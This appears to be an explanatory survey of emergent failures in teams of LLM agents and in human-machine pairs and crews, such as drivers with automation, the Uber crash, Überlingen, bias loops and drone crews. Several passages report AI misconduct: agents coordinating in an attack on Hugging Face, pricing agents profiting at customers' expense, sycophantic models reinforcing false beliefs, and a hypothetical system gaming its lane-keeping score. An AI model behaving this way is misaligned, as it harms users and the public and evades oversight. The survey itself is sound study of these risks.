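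Using more capable models may make groups worse at correcting errors. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models reached almost total agreement and corrected very few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. The paper attributes this to capable models giving more persuasive reasons, which makes the others more likely to defer to them. It is a position paper, so its results need confirmation from researchers who are not arguing for a particular view.

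### Teams compared with single agents

A list of failures cannot show whether a team does worse than one agent would have done alone. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept the instructions, the tools and the total amount of computation the same, and changed only the structure:

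- **Single agent.** One agent does everything.
- **Independent.** Several agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised.** A coordinating agent divides the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised.** The agents discuss the task in rounds until they agree.
- **Hybrid.** A coordinator is in charge, but the agents can also talk to each other.

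The table gives average success rates for three of these structures. The rates for independent teams on the first three tasks are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
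| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Financial analysis is the clearest case for teams. One agent can study official filings while another reads the news, and a coordinator can combine the findings. Decentralised teams also did slightly better than a single agent on web research (35%) and office work (66%).

The opposite happened in the planning task. To make a wall in the game Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting was necessary. The agents shared a fixed number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so every message left fewer for the task. The loss might have been smaller with more tokens, so some of it is due to the tokens spent on messages rather than a harmful interaction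 between agents.

Adding agents helped least where a single agent already did well, and usually brought no benefit once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This result held up best in Kim, Gu and colleagues' statistical checks, which matters because they tested only six kinds of task. As models improve, single agents will pass that level on more tasks, unless developers move on to harder ones.

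### What error amplification means

Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised teams. The first figure cannot mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as one agent, because the study's table shows that a single agent already fails more than half of the time.

A simple bound leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that n agents each do part of a job, that each independently makes an error with probability p, and that any error spoils the result. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that this is never more than n times p. For three agents with a 10% error rate, it is 27%, or 2.7 times the rate for one agent. Under these assumptions, three or four unchecked agents can raise the error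 rate at most fourfold, far less than a factor of 17.

Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated the 17.2 from the logs of each run, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures create. For failed tasks, they give a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.3 between teams and single agents. This roughly matches the table, where a single agent fails about 54% of the time and an independent team about 62%, averaged over the six tasks, a ratio of 1.14. Error amplification also had no significant effect on success once they accounted for other features of the teams. The ranking of the structures is therefore more useful than the size of the numbers. It supports the common-sense view that somebody should check the parts before they are put together.

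Kim, Gu and colleagues also counted errors by type. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, cannot occur with a single agent. They occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom. But centralised teams forgot facts established earlier in the task at a rate of only 8.3%, compared with about 16% to 25% for single agents. On financial analysis, this reduction in forgetting more than made up for the added coordination failures.

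These figures measure task success, but a team can succeed at its task while behaving badly. The pricing agents, for example, earned their firms high profits at customers' expense. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the August report by the evaluation group METR, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation coordinated at scale in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A benchmark that records only task completion cannot detect such conduct. To compare the conduct of single agents and groups, experimenters would have to give both the same tasks, tools and permissions, and count forbidden actions as well as correct answers.

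### Separating poor instructions from interaction

Many failures that look like poor teamwork have mundane causes, such as incorrectly formatted output. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which a model must first list, in an exact format, the agents it wants to recruit. With a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, format errors made up 53% of the errors on one set of questions and 57% on another, and they prevented the team from producing an answer. The researchers chose this case because its results were unusually poor, and a stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. Still, it would be wrong to attribute more than half of the errors in this case to failures of cooperation.

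The simplest way to find the source of a failure is to read the logs and mark the agent and the step that caused it. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists several collections and tools for this. Someone reading the logs can see that an agent ignored a message but cannot be sure the run would have succeeded if the agent had read it.

Counterfactual replay deals with that problem by returning to one step, correcting it, and letting the run continue. If the team now succeeds, the step mattered. Fish and colleagues did much the same when they replaced a pricing agent's reasoning. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so one successful replay may be luck, and researchers need to repeat both the original and the corrected version many times.

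Another method is to introduce an error deliberately and track its spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and measured what share of the team had adopted it after each message. Because the source of the error was known, anything that happened afterwards was the result of interaction. In a chain, the error moved from one agent to the next. In a more closely connected team, an agent may hear it from several others, and each repetition makes it more convincing. If every colleague who believes the error has a 30% chance of passing it on, an agent with one such colleague adopts it 30% of the time. With three, the chance is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 66%, and with five it is 83%. Adding a link between two agents can therefore do harm even if both work well. As with the line of cars, the outcome depends on whether each step passes on more than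 it received.

Researchers can also vary the instructions and the team separately. The failure rates below are invented, but they show why the two causes may be impossible to pull apart:

| | Clear instructions | Vague instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 15% |
| Team | 12% | 40% |

Rewriting the team's vague instructions cuts its failure rate from 40% to 12%, a drop of 28 percentage points. The same vague instructions raise a single agent's failure rate by only 5 points. The other 23 points appear only when agents interact, perhaps because each agent fills the gaps in its own way and they then build on incompatible guesses. Better instructions are still the right repair, but a failure can result from poor instructions and still be emergent. The 44.2% of failures that Cemri and colleagues attribute to system design are therefore not all evidence against interaction as a cause.

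Most taxonomies have not gone this far. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure, because causes can combine. However, it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot establish whether a behaviour is more common in failed runs than in successful ones. For example, agents might ignore another agent's message in 30% of both.

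## Feedback between one person and one machine

A feedback loop can form between just one person and one machine. A driver using a lane-keeping system reacts to what the system does, and the system reacts to the driver. Even if each behaves sensibly alone, together they may settle into a pattern that neither the driver nor the designers wanted.

### Two decision loops

The driver and the system each run a cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations imply), deciding and acting. Suppose the system completes 50 cycles a second, and the driver needs a second to understand something unexpected. At 70 mph, the car travels 31 metres in that second. If the driver swerves around a pothole, the system may treat the swerve as a drift out of the lane and steer back. The driver feels the wheel pull and pushes harder against it, which the system registers as a larger drift. By the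 time the driver understands the pull, the system has adjusted its steering many times.

A slower loop runs over weeks. The driver learns what the system can handle and pays less attention to those things, and a system that learns from the driver changes too. A short trial, or a simulation with a driver who never adapts, will miss this loop.

### Automation surprise and mode confusion

An automation surprise is an action by a machine that its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. A common cause is mode confusion, in which the operator is mistaken about which mode the machine is in. For example, in a hypothetical car with separate functions for speed and steering, turning the wheel by hand switches off the steering function but leaves the speed function on.

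| Event | What the car controls | What the driver thinks it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Driver switches on both functions | Speed and steering | Speed and steering |
| Driver steers around a pothole | Speed | Speed and steering |
| Road bends to the left | Speed | Speed and steering |

At the bend, the car goes straight on at full speed. The software worked as specified, and the driver's assumption was reasonable. The mismatch began at the pothole, but there was no sign of it until the bend. Engineers can search for such sequences with model checking, which explores every state a model can reach. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2013) cites John Rushby's 2002 work applying model checking to mode confusion.

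Some machines also change mode without any command. The cruise control in Gunter and colleagues' road test, for example, switched itself off when the traffic slowed too much. A driver who hasn't pressed anything has little reason to check what the car is doing.

Training reduces overreliance on automation but does not eliminate it. Kahn and colleagues compared the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concluded that an interface can lead to overreliance even in highly trained pilots. They found risks in both philosophies and advised manufacturers to choose one, apply it consistently and explain any departure from it to existing users.

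### Complacency

Complacency is a loss of vigilance in a person assigned to monitor a machine. Every uneventful trip gives a driver a reason to watch less, and watching less has no visible effect until the machine makes a mistake. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Complacent drivers mostly make errors of omission, while the Patriot crews who approved mistaken engagements made errors of commission.

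People may stop paying attention while supervising an automated system even when they know the danger. In 2016, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but needs a driver to supervise it. He wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Within weeks, Autopilot was involved in its first fatal accident in the United States.

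The US road safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found that foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal ones. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts through a software update, but the regulator opened a new investigation four months later. These counts show that complacency occurs on real roads, but determining whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall would require a comparison with similar trips without it.

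A more reliable machine can make the pair less safe if the person pays less attention as a result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 kilometres and an alert driver catches 99% of these mistakes. One then gets through every million kilometres. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, but the driver relaxes and catches only 80% of its mistakes, one gets through every 500,000 kilometres. A smaller loss of attention would leave the pair safer than before, so engineers have to measure the driver's attention as well as the machine's error rate to find out which happens.

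### The Uber test-car collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

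| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for a second | Looks up about a second before impact |
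| 0.2 | Alert sounds and the software begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering disengages the software | Steers left |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that the object was moving steadily towards the car's lane. The designers had also not accounted for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

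Uber built in the one-second wait deliberately because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. In an emergency, the software paused while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, and it gave no alert during the pause. If braking within its limits could not then prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

Removing the pause alone would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Steady braking from there at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, but Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. The software needed to recognise the danger earlier. In Uber's simulation, revised software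 did so and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. Nineteen minutes before the crash, an alert had warned her that the software was disengaging, and she had taken control within three seconds. The alert in the emergency came 0.2 seconds before impact.

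Several of Uber's decisions had left the car dependent on her. In autumn 2017, it cut the crew from two operators to one so it could run more cars, after a tablet made unusual events easier to log. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its checks found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

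Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Disabling Volvo's system prevented these interactions but removed a safeguard. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

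The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's unsafe crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. No sensor had failed, but the crash is not a pure case of emergence because the software had serious gaps and the operator broke a rule. It still involved an interaction between the two safeguards, since the software relied on the operator to handle emergencies and she relied on it to watch the road. Neither could detect that the other had missed the pedestrian.

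*Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022) treats the car and its operator as a team of two, and argues that a machine in such a team must alert its partner whenever it detects a change that affects the team. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

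### Behavioural adaptation

People also respond to protection by taking more risk. *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (Melman, Beckers and Abbink, 2020) describes a simulator study in which a system helped drivers stay in lane by applying forces to the steering wheel. At a fixed speed, this made driving safer and more comfortable. But when drivers could choose their speed, they drove faster and lost those benefits.

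Some theories explain this by assuming that drivers keep the difficulty or risk they feel roughly constant. For illustration, suppose difficulty is the car's speed multiplied by the share of the steering left to the driver. Someone who is comfortable at 100 km/h without help will speed up to 111 km/h if the system does 10% of the steering, because 111 × 0.9 is about 100. At that speed the car has 23% more kinetic energy to lose in a crash.

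Melman and colleagues describe a remedy that uses the same adaptation. When the system gave less help above the speed limit, drivers settled around the limit, where they still had the benefits. For example, if the limit is 100 km/h and the help fades to nothing by 102 km/h, the driver would settle just below 102.

A learning system could make the problem harder to detect. Suppose its designers reward it for keeping the car in its lane, regardless of who steers. A driver who feels supported takes more risks, the system gives more support to compensate, and the driver contributes even less. The car stays in its lane, so the designers cannot tell from the system's score that it is gradually replacing the driver. The harm may appear only when the car leaves its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for) and the driver has to take over. Training the system on recordings of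 people driving without assistance would not prevent this, because those drivers had no system to adapt to.

Melman and colleagues recommend using knowledge of how people drive when setting the system's goals, predicting how drivers will adapt to the system, and designing the controls so that disagreements are easy to notice and correct. They favour haptic shared control, in which driver and system both apply force to the steering wheel. A driver who feels an unwanted pull can push back immediately, without first working out which mode the car is in.

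Their article is a short position paper with no new experiment. Its most direct support is the 2017 simulator study, but people may take risks in a simulator that they would avoid on a road. The paper also describes a driver model that reproduced known reactions to narrow roads and oncoming traffic and steered a test car around a parked vehicle much as a person would. They claim that the combined approach outperformed partial versions on a test track and avoided undesired behaviour in simulators, but they give no figures or references for either claim.

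Regulators have begun to consider these effects. According to the research organisation TNO (2025), the Dutch infrastructure ministry may begin to assess how driver and system interact as part of its approval process for new vehicle types.

### How bias can grow between a person and a machine

A machine that learns from people's judgements can return their biases in a stronger form. Let b(t) be a person's bias in round t. The machine exaggerates it by a factor a, so the machine's bias is a × b(t). The person then moves a share w of the way towards the machine:

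b(t + 1) = b(t) + w[a × b(t) − b(t)] = b(t)[1 + w(a − 1)]

If a is 1.3 and w is 0.3, the bias grows by 9% a round and about doubles in eight rounds (1.09<sup>8</sup> is 1.99). As in the line of cars, small gains at each step compound into a large one. If the machine only copies the person's bias, a is 1 and the bias stays the same. If the machine is less biased than the person, a is below 1 and the bias shrinks.

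The doubling depends on developers retraining the machine after every round. If they train it only once, its bias stays at 1.3 times the person's original bias, and the person can only approach that level. After eight rounds, the person's bias is 1.28 times what it was at the start, instead of double. The model also assumes that people never correct themselves. Someone who reduced their bias by a tenth of its original size each round, for instance after seeing the right answers, would more than cancel the growth.

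### Glickman and Sharot's experiments

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested one turn of this loop. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers chose it 65% of the time.

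The same network was 96% accurate when trained on the correct answers, so its bias came from the human data. Noise in the data made the bias grow. When trained on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", the network answered "more sad" every time. The faces could not predict the random answers, so always giving the slightly more common one was the most accurate option.

New participants then judged 300 sets each. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. The main measure was the answer they gave before seeing the network's, which showed what they had learned from earlier rounds. Participants had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, and this rose to 61.4% in the last of six blocks, about three-quarters of the way to the network's bias.

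For comparison, Glickman and Sharot built a chain made up only of people. One group saw the original participants' answers, then judged new sets alone and chose "more sad" 55% of the time. Another group then worked with those answers instead of the network's. In two more groups, the researchers misled participants about whether their partner was a person or an AI. Each row of the table covers 50 participants and gives averages over all six blocks. The effect size d is the change in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

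| Actual partner | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers | Effect size d | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 0.84 | 33% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 points | 0.49 | 17% |
| Person | AI | 2.5 points | 0.29 | 32% |
| Person | Person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 0.10 | 11% |

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an algorithm that overestimated the figure raised their estimates by about two points (d = 0.28), while working with an accurate algorithm reduced their errors (d = 0.32). Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about equal.

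The researchers also used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

None of these experiments ran the loop for several rounds. Nobody retrained the network on the newly biased participants, so the doubling in the model remains hypothetical. Glickman and Sharot also did not test how long the learned bias lasts.

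### Later studies of bias and agreement

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the comparison between human and machine partners, but later work supports parts of the mechanism. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found in several samples that simulated biased AI strengthened people's stereotypes about pictures of White men and women.

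*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* examines whether people keep making a biased system's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants first classified tissue samples with the system's recommendations, then classified more without them. Earlier research by Vicente and Matute found that people carried over such errors. As the title indicates, the new study found that warnings reduced this effect.

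A chatbot can strengthen a false belief without saying anything untrue. Suppose someone trying to discover a rule for number sequences guesses "ascending even numbers", but the rule is "any ascending numbers". If a chatbot suggests 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 14, both examples fit the rule, but neither can expose the mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically how examples selected to fit a person's guess can mislead even a rational person. In its experiment, 105 people's confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds with an ordinary GPT model. The effect was small (d = 0.24), and confidence does harm only if the guess is wrong.

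People may also come to prefer a machine that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, found that flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but increased their trust in the model. If developers then train models on users' preferences, they can reinforce the flattery, creating a feedback loop. Dohnány et al. argue that in long conversations such loops could reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable users, but they propose a framework and do not measure the effect.

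### Machine and human partners compared

The experiment with faces supports the claim that a machine partner can spread bias more than a human one. However, the network was also much more biased than the human partners, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time compared with their 55%. In the group that mistook the network for a person, participants' own bias still rose by 3.9 points. A human partner as biased and consistent as the network might therefore have a similar effect.

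Believing that the partner was an AI added another 2.5 points. Both the partner's answers and the label seem to matter, but with only 50 people in each group, how much each contributes is uncertain. The result also comes from one quick visual task, so it does not show that people in general avoid amplifying each other's errors. Players in the beer game clearly did amplify them.

The evidence includes no similar comparison for complacency and behavioural adaptation. Passengers also stop watching the road when a good human driver is at the wheel, and a driver might take more risks with an experienced instructor in the next seat. To compare the two kinds of partner, researchers could tell half the people supervising a simulated car that software is driving and the other half that a person is. Both groups would see the same driving and the same rare mistakes. If the group told that software was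 driving missed more of the mistakes, the difference would come from their beliefs about machines.

Such a test would leave out a human partner's ability to notice that a colleague has stopped paying attention and say so. Uber had encouraged its operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but after it removed the second operator, nobody else was in the car to see the phone.

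## Coordination in teams of people and machines

A second operator in the Uber car could have helped only by noticing the phone and speaking up in time. In any team, members who each do their own job well can still produce a bad result if information arrives late, if they expect different things to happen next, or if two of them give conflicting orders.

### What a team needs beyond individual skill

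Members of a good team send each other information before anyone asks for it. Researchers call this pushing information, and call asking for it pulling. A nurse who tells the surgeon that the patient's blood pressure is falling is pushing information. If the nurse waits for a question, the surgeon learns of the problem later, or not at all, because a surgeon who suspects nothing has no reason to ask.

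Team members can anticipate each other's needs only if they understand the situation in similar ways. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard account of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Team members do not all need the same knowledge, but their understandings have to be compatible. Suppose a drone is flying at 2,000 feet, its camera needs 3,000, and both the pilot and the photographer realise that the photo will fail. If the pilot expects the photographer to change the lens, and the photographer expects the pilot to climb, neither acts and they miss the photo.

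In a mixed team, this understanding has to be mutual. According to *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, the pilot needs to know the machine's mode, limits, intended actions and confidence, while the machine needs a usable model of the pilot's intentions, attention and workload. Displaying all of the machine's information would not solve the problem, because the pilot would have more to read.

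A team also needs to know whose decision counts when plans conflict. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment in which one person monitored four software agents that were identifying targets. The arrangements tested included "consent", with the person in the loop, and "veto", with the person on the loop. These look similar while the person keeps up, but when the person is too busy to respond, the agent waits under consent, whereas under veto its own decision stands.

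### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports the most direct comparison of mixed and all-human teams, an experiment with a simulated drone. Crews of three photographed targets on the ground and communicated by typed messages. The navigator planned the route and knew the altitude and speed limits at each point, the pilot flew the drone, and the photographer operated the camera. For each target, the navigator had to tell the pilot about it, the pilot and photographer had to agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer had to confirm that the picture was good.

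The researchers compared three types of crew, with ten crews of each type. They differed only in the pilot:

- **Synthetic.** The pilot was a computer model of human thinking, with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.
- **Novice.** The pilot was an inexperienced participant, like the other two members.
- **Expert.** The pilot was an experimenter who followed a script for giving and requesting information at the right time.

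Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, each with 11 or 12 targets. Crews and pilots began with 1,000 points and lost some for each shortcoming. The table gives averages.

| | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
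| General status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The mission scores of the synthetic and novice crews did not differ significantly, but the synthetic crews were significantly less efficient at each target, and their pilot performed significantly worse than the novices. The peer-reviewed account, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), reaches the same conclusion about mission scores and efficiency.

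Before it joined a human crew, the synthetic pilot had an overall score of 889 in 120 test runs with simple software agents in the other two roles, which is above the novices' average. With human partners, its average fell to 608. Testing the pilot without people therefore did not reveal its difficulties. Part of the drop may simply be because the program stopped responding to its crew in four of the 50 missions. The researchers replaced those four scores with statistical estimates.

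### Sending information and asking for it

Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with a synthetic pilot asked for information more than they volunteered it. A sample of messages in Cooke (2019), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, suggests that this can cause delays. The synthetic pilot asked which point came next, and the navigator answered 56 seconds later. With 12 targets in 40 minutes, a crew has an average of 200 seconds for each, so the wait took more than a quarter of that time.

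The message counts only partly fit this description. Synthetic crews gave fewer status updates and repeated more requests, but they asked about each other's status less often than the other crews. Their inquiries stayed between five and six per mission, while those of novice crews fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last. Expert crews also asked less over time. The human crews seem to have learned what their colleagues would need.

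The synthetic pilot's habits may also have spread to its human partners. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) reports that researchers noticed the pilot did not anticipate what its partners needed, and that the partners seemed to stop anticipating what it needed. The drone experiment was not designed to test this effect, but Lematta compares it with an experiment by Chiou and Lee in which people shared fewer resources with a less cooperative software agent. If one member's silence makes the others quieter, the crew also loses some of the others' messages.

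Good habits can spread in the same way. The expert pilot followed a script, and crews with that pilot did best on nearly every measure. People can therefore write down at least part of the skill that the synthetic pilot most lacked, so designers could try to build it into a machine.

In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues told half of the crews that their human pilot was synthetic. Those crews gave the pilot more suggestions, reported a lower workload in later missions and liked the pilot more. As in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, the label alone changed how people behaved. A difference between mixed and all-human teams may therefore come partly from what people expect of machines.

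### How crews met unexpected obstacles

The three-way experiment included "roadblocks", such as a new target appearing during a mission. Expert crews' odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times those of novice crews and about seven times those of synthetic crews. Synthetic crews overcame fewer roadblocks than novice crews, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review, states that mixed teams are worse at coordinating their awareness and at reorganising when something new happens, which is a firmer conclusion than this experiment alone supports.

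A later experiment tested how crews handled failures. An experimenter secretly played the synthetic pilot and failed on cue in ten missions. Sometimes a display stopped working, or the pilot misunderstood a message. Near the end of the last mission, the pilot behaved as if an attacker had taken control, flying into the wrong area while sending normal messages. Cooke reports that crews overcame 65% of the display failures, 64% of the misunderstandings and 41% of the simulated attacks.

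With practice, crews got better at handling display failures but worse at handling the pilot's misunderstandings. Trust may be part of the reason. In *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) found that trust in the pilot fell over time and was lowest in the crews that performed worst. People who no longer trust a partner may put less effort into correcting it, which would lead to more failures and even less trust. The experiment does not establish that this loop exists, and without all-human crews it cannot show whether people would have been more patient with a human pilot who misunderstood them.

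Cooke also measured how regular each crew's coordination was. For each target, the researchers divided the time from the navigator's first message to the photographer's confirmation by the time from the pilot's negotiation to the same confirmation. They then estimated whether small changes in the sequence of ratios tended to fade or grow. In synthetic crews they tended to fade, which made these crews the most stable. That would be an advantage in a line of cars, but a crew has to change its routine when the situation changes. The crews that performed best had coordination that was neither very rigid nor very loose.

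These experiments show only that when one particular program replaced a novice pilot, crews coordinated less efficiently but achieved similar mission scores. With only ten crews of each type, a moderate difference in mission scores could easily have gone undetected. Participants also needed message templates, because the synthetic pilot might not recognise a misspelled target name. A current language model would handle the misspellings, but it might still fail to communicate at the right moment. The program filled a role designed for a person, which may not be the best use of a machine.

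### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance work had disabled part of his equipment, including a visual warning of conflicts. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision.

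Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals and give the crews opposite instructions. Seven seconds after the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, TCAS told them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend, and they continued when the controller repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

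| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends, following TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev descends, following the controller** | Tupolev passes below | Both descend and collide |
| **Tupolev climbs, following TCAS** | Tupolev passes above | Aircraft move apart |

Either instruction to the Tupolev could have prevented the collision. The controller's instruction to descend would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time their paths crossed. But TCAS did not report its instructions to the controller, so he did not know that the Boeing was also descending. The Boeing's crew told him by radio shortly before the impact, but he missed the message. As with the drone crews, essential information did not reach the person who needed it in time.

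It was also unclear which of the two instructions took priority. German investigators criticised the international rules on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions. The danger was already known from January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb.

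In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction.

Whether or not the machine has better judgement than the controller, the safest policy is for both crews to follow TCAS, because it had coordinated its instructions to the two aircraft while the controller was directing only one. This still fails if one crew disobeys, and engineers later improved the software's ability to detect this and reverse its instructions.

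Thin staffing and disabled equipment contributed to the Überlingen collision, so it is not a pure case of undesired emergence. Two human controllers could also give conflicting orders, but people who share a room or a radio channel have a chance to hear the conflict. Neither the controller nor TCAS could detect their conflict this way.

### When a person and an AI outperform both alone

Other researchers have studied whether combining a person with an AI system improves results at all. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives its main figures. The effect size g, like d in the experiment with faces, is in standard deviations, and a positive value means the combination did better.

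| Combination compared with | Effect size g |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

So AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A short calculation explains why a strong AI is hard to improve on. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases. A person reviews every answer, corrects a share c of its mistakes and wrongly changes a share s of its correct answers. The final accuracy is:

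a + (1 − a)c − as

A person and an AI together are more accurate than the AI alone only if (1 − a) × c > a × s, where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and s is the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. For example, if the person corrects 40% of the mistakes and spoils 5% of the correct answers, an AI that is 80% accurate alone reaches 84% with the person's help. An AI that is 90% accurate drops to 89.5%, and one that is 95% accurate drops to 92.3%. The person's skill is the same in each case, but a more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to spoil.

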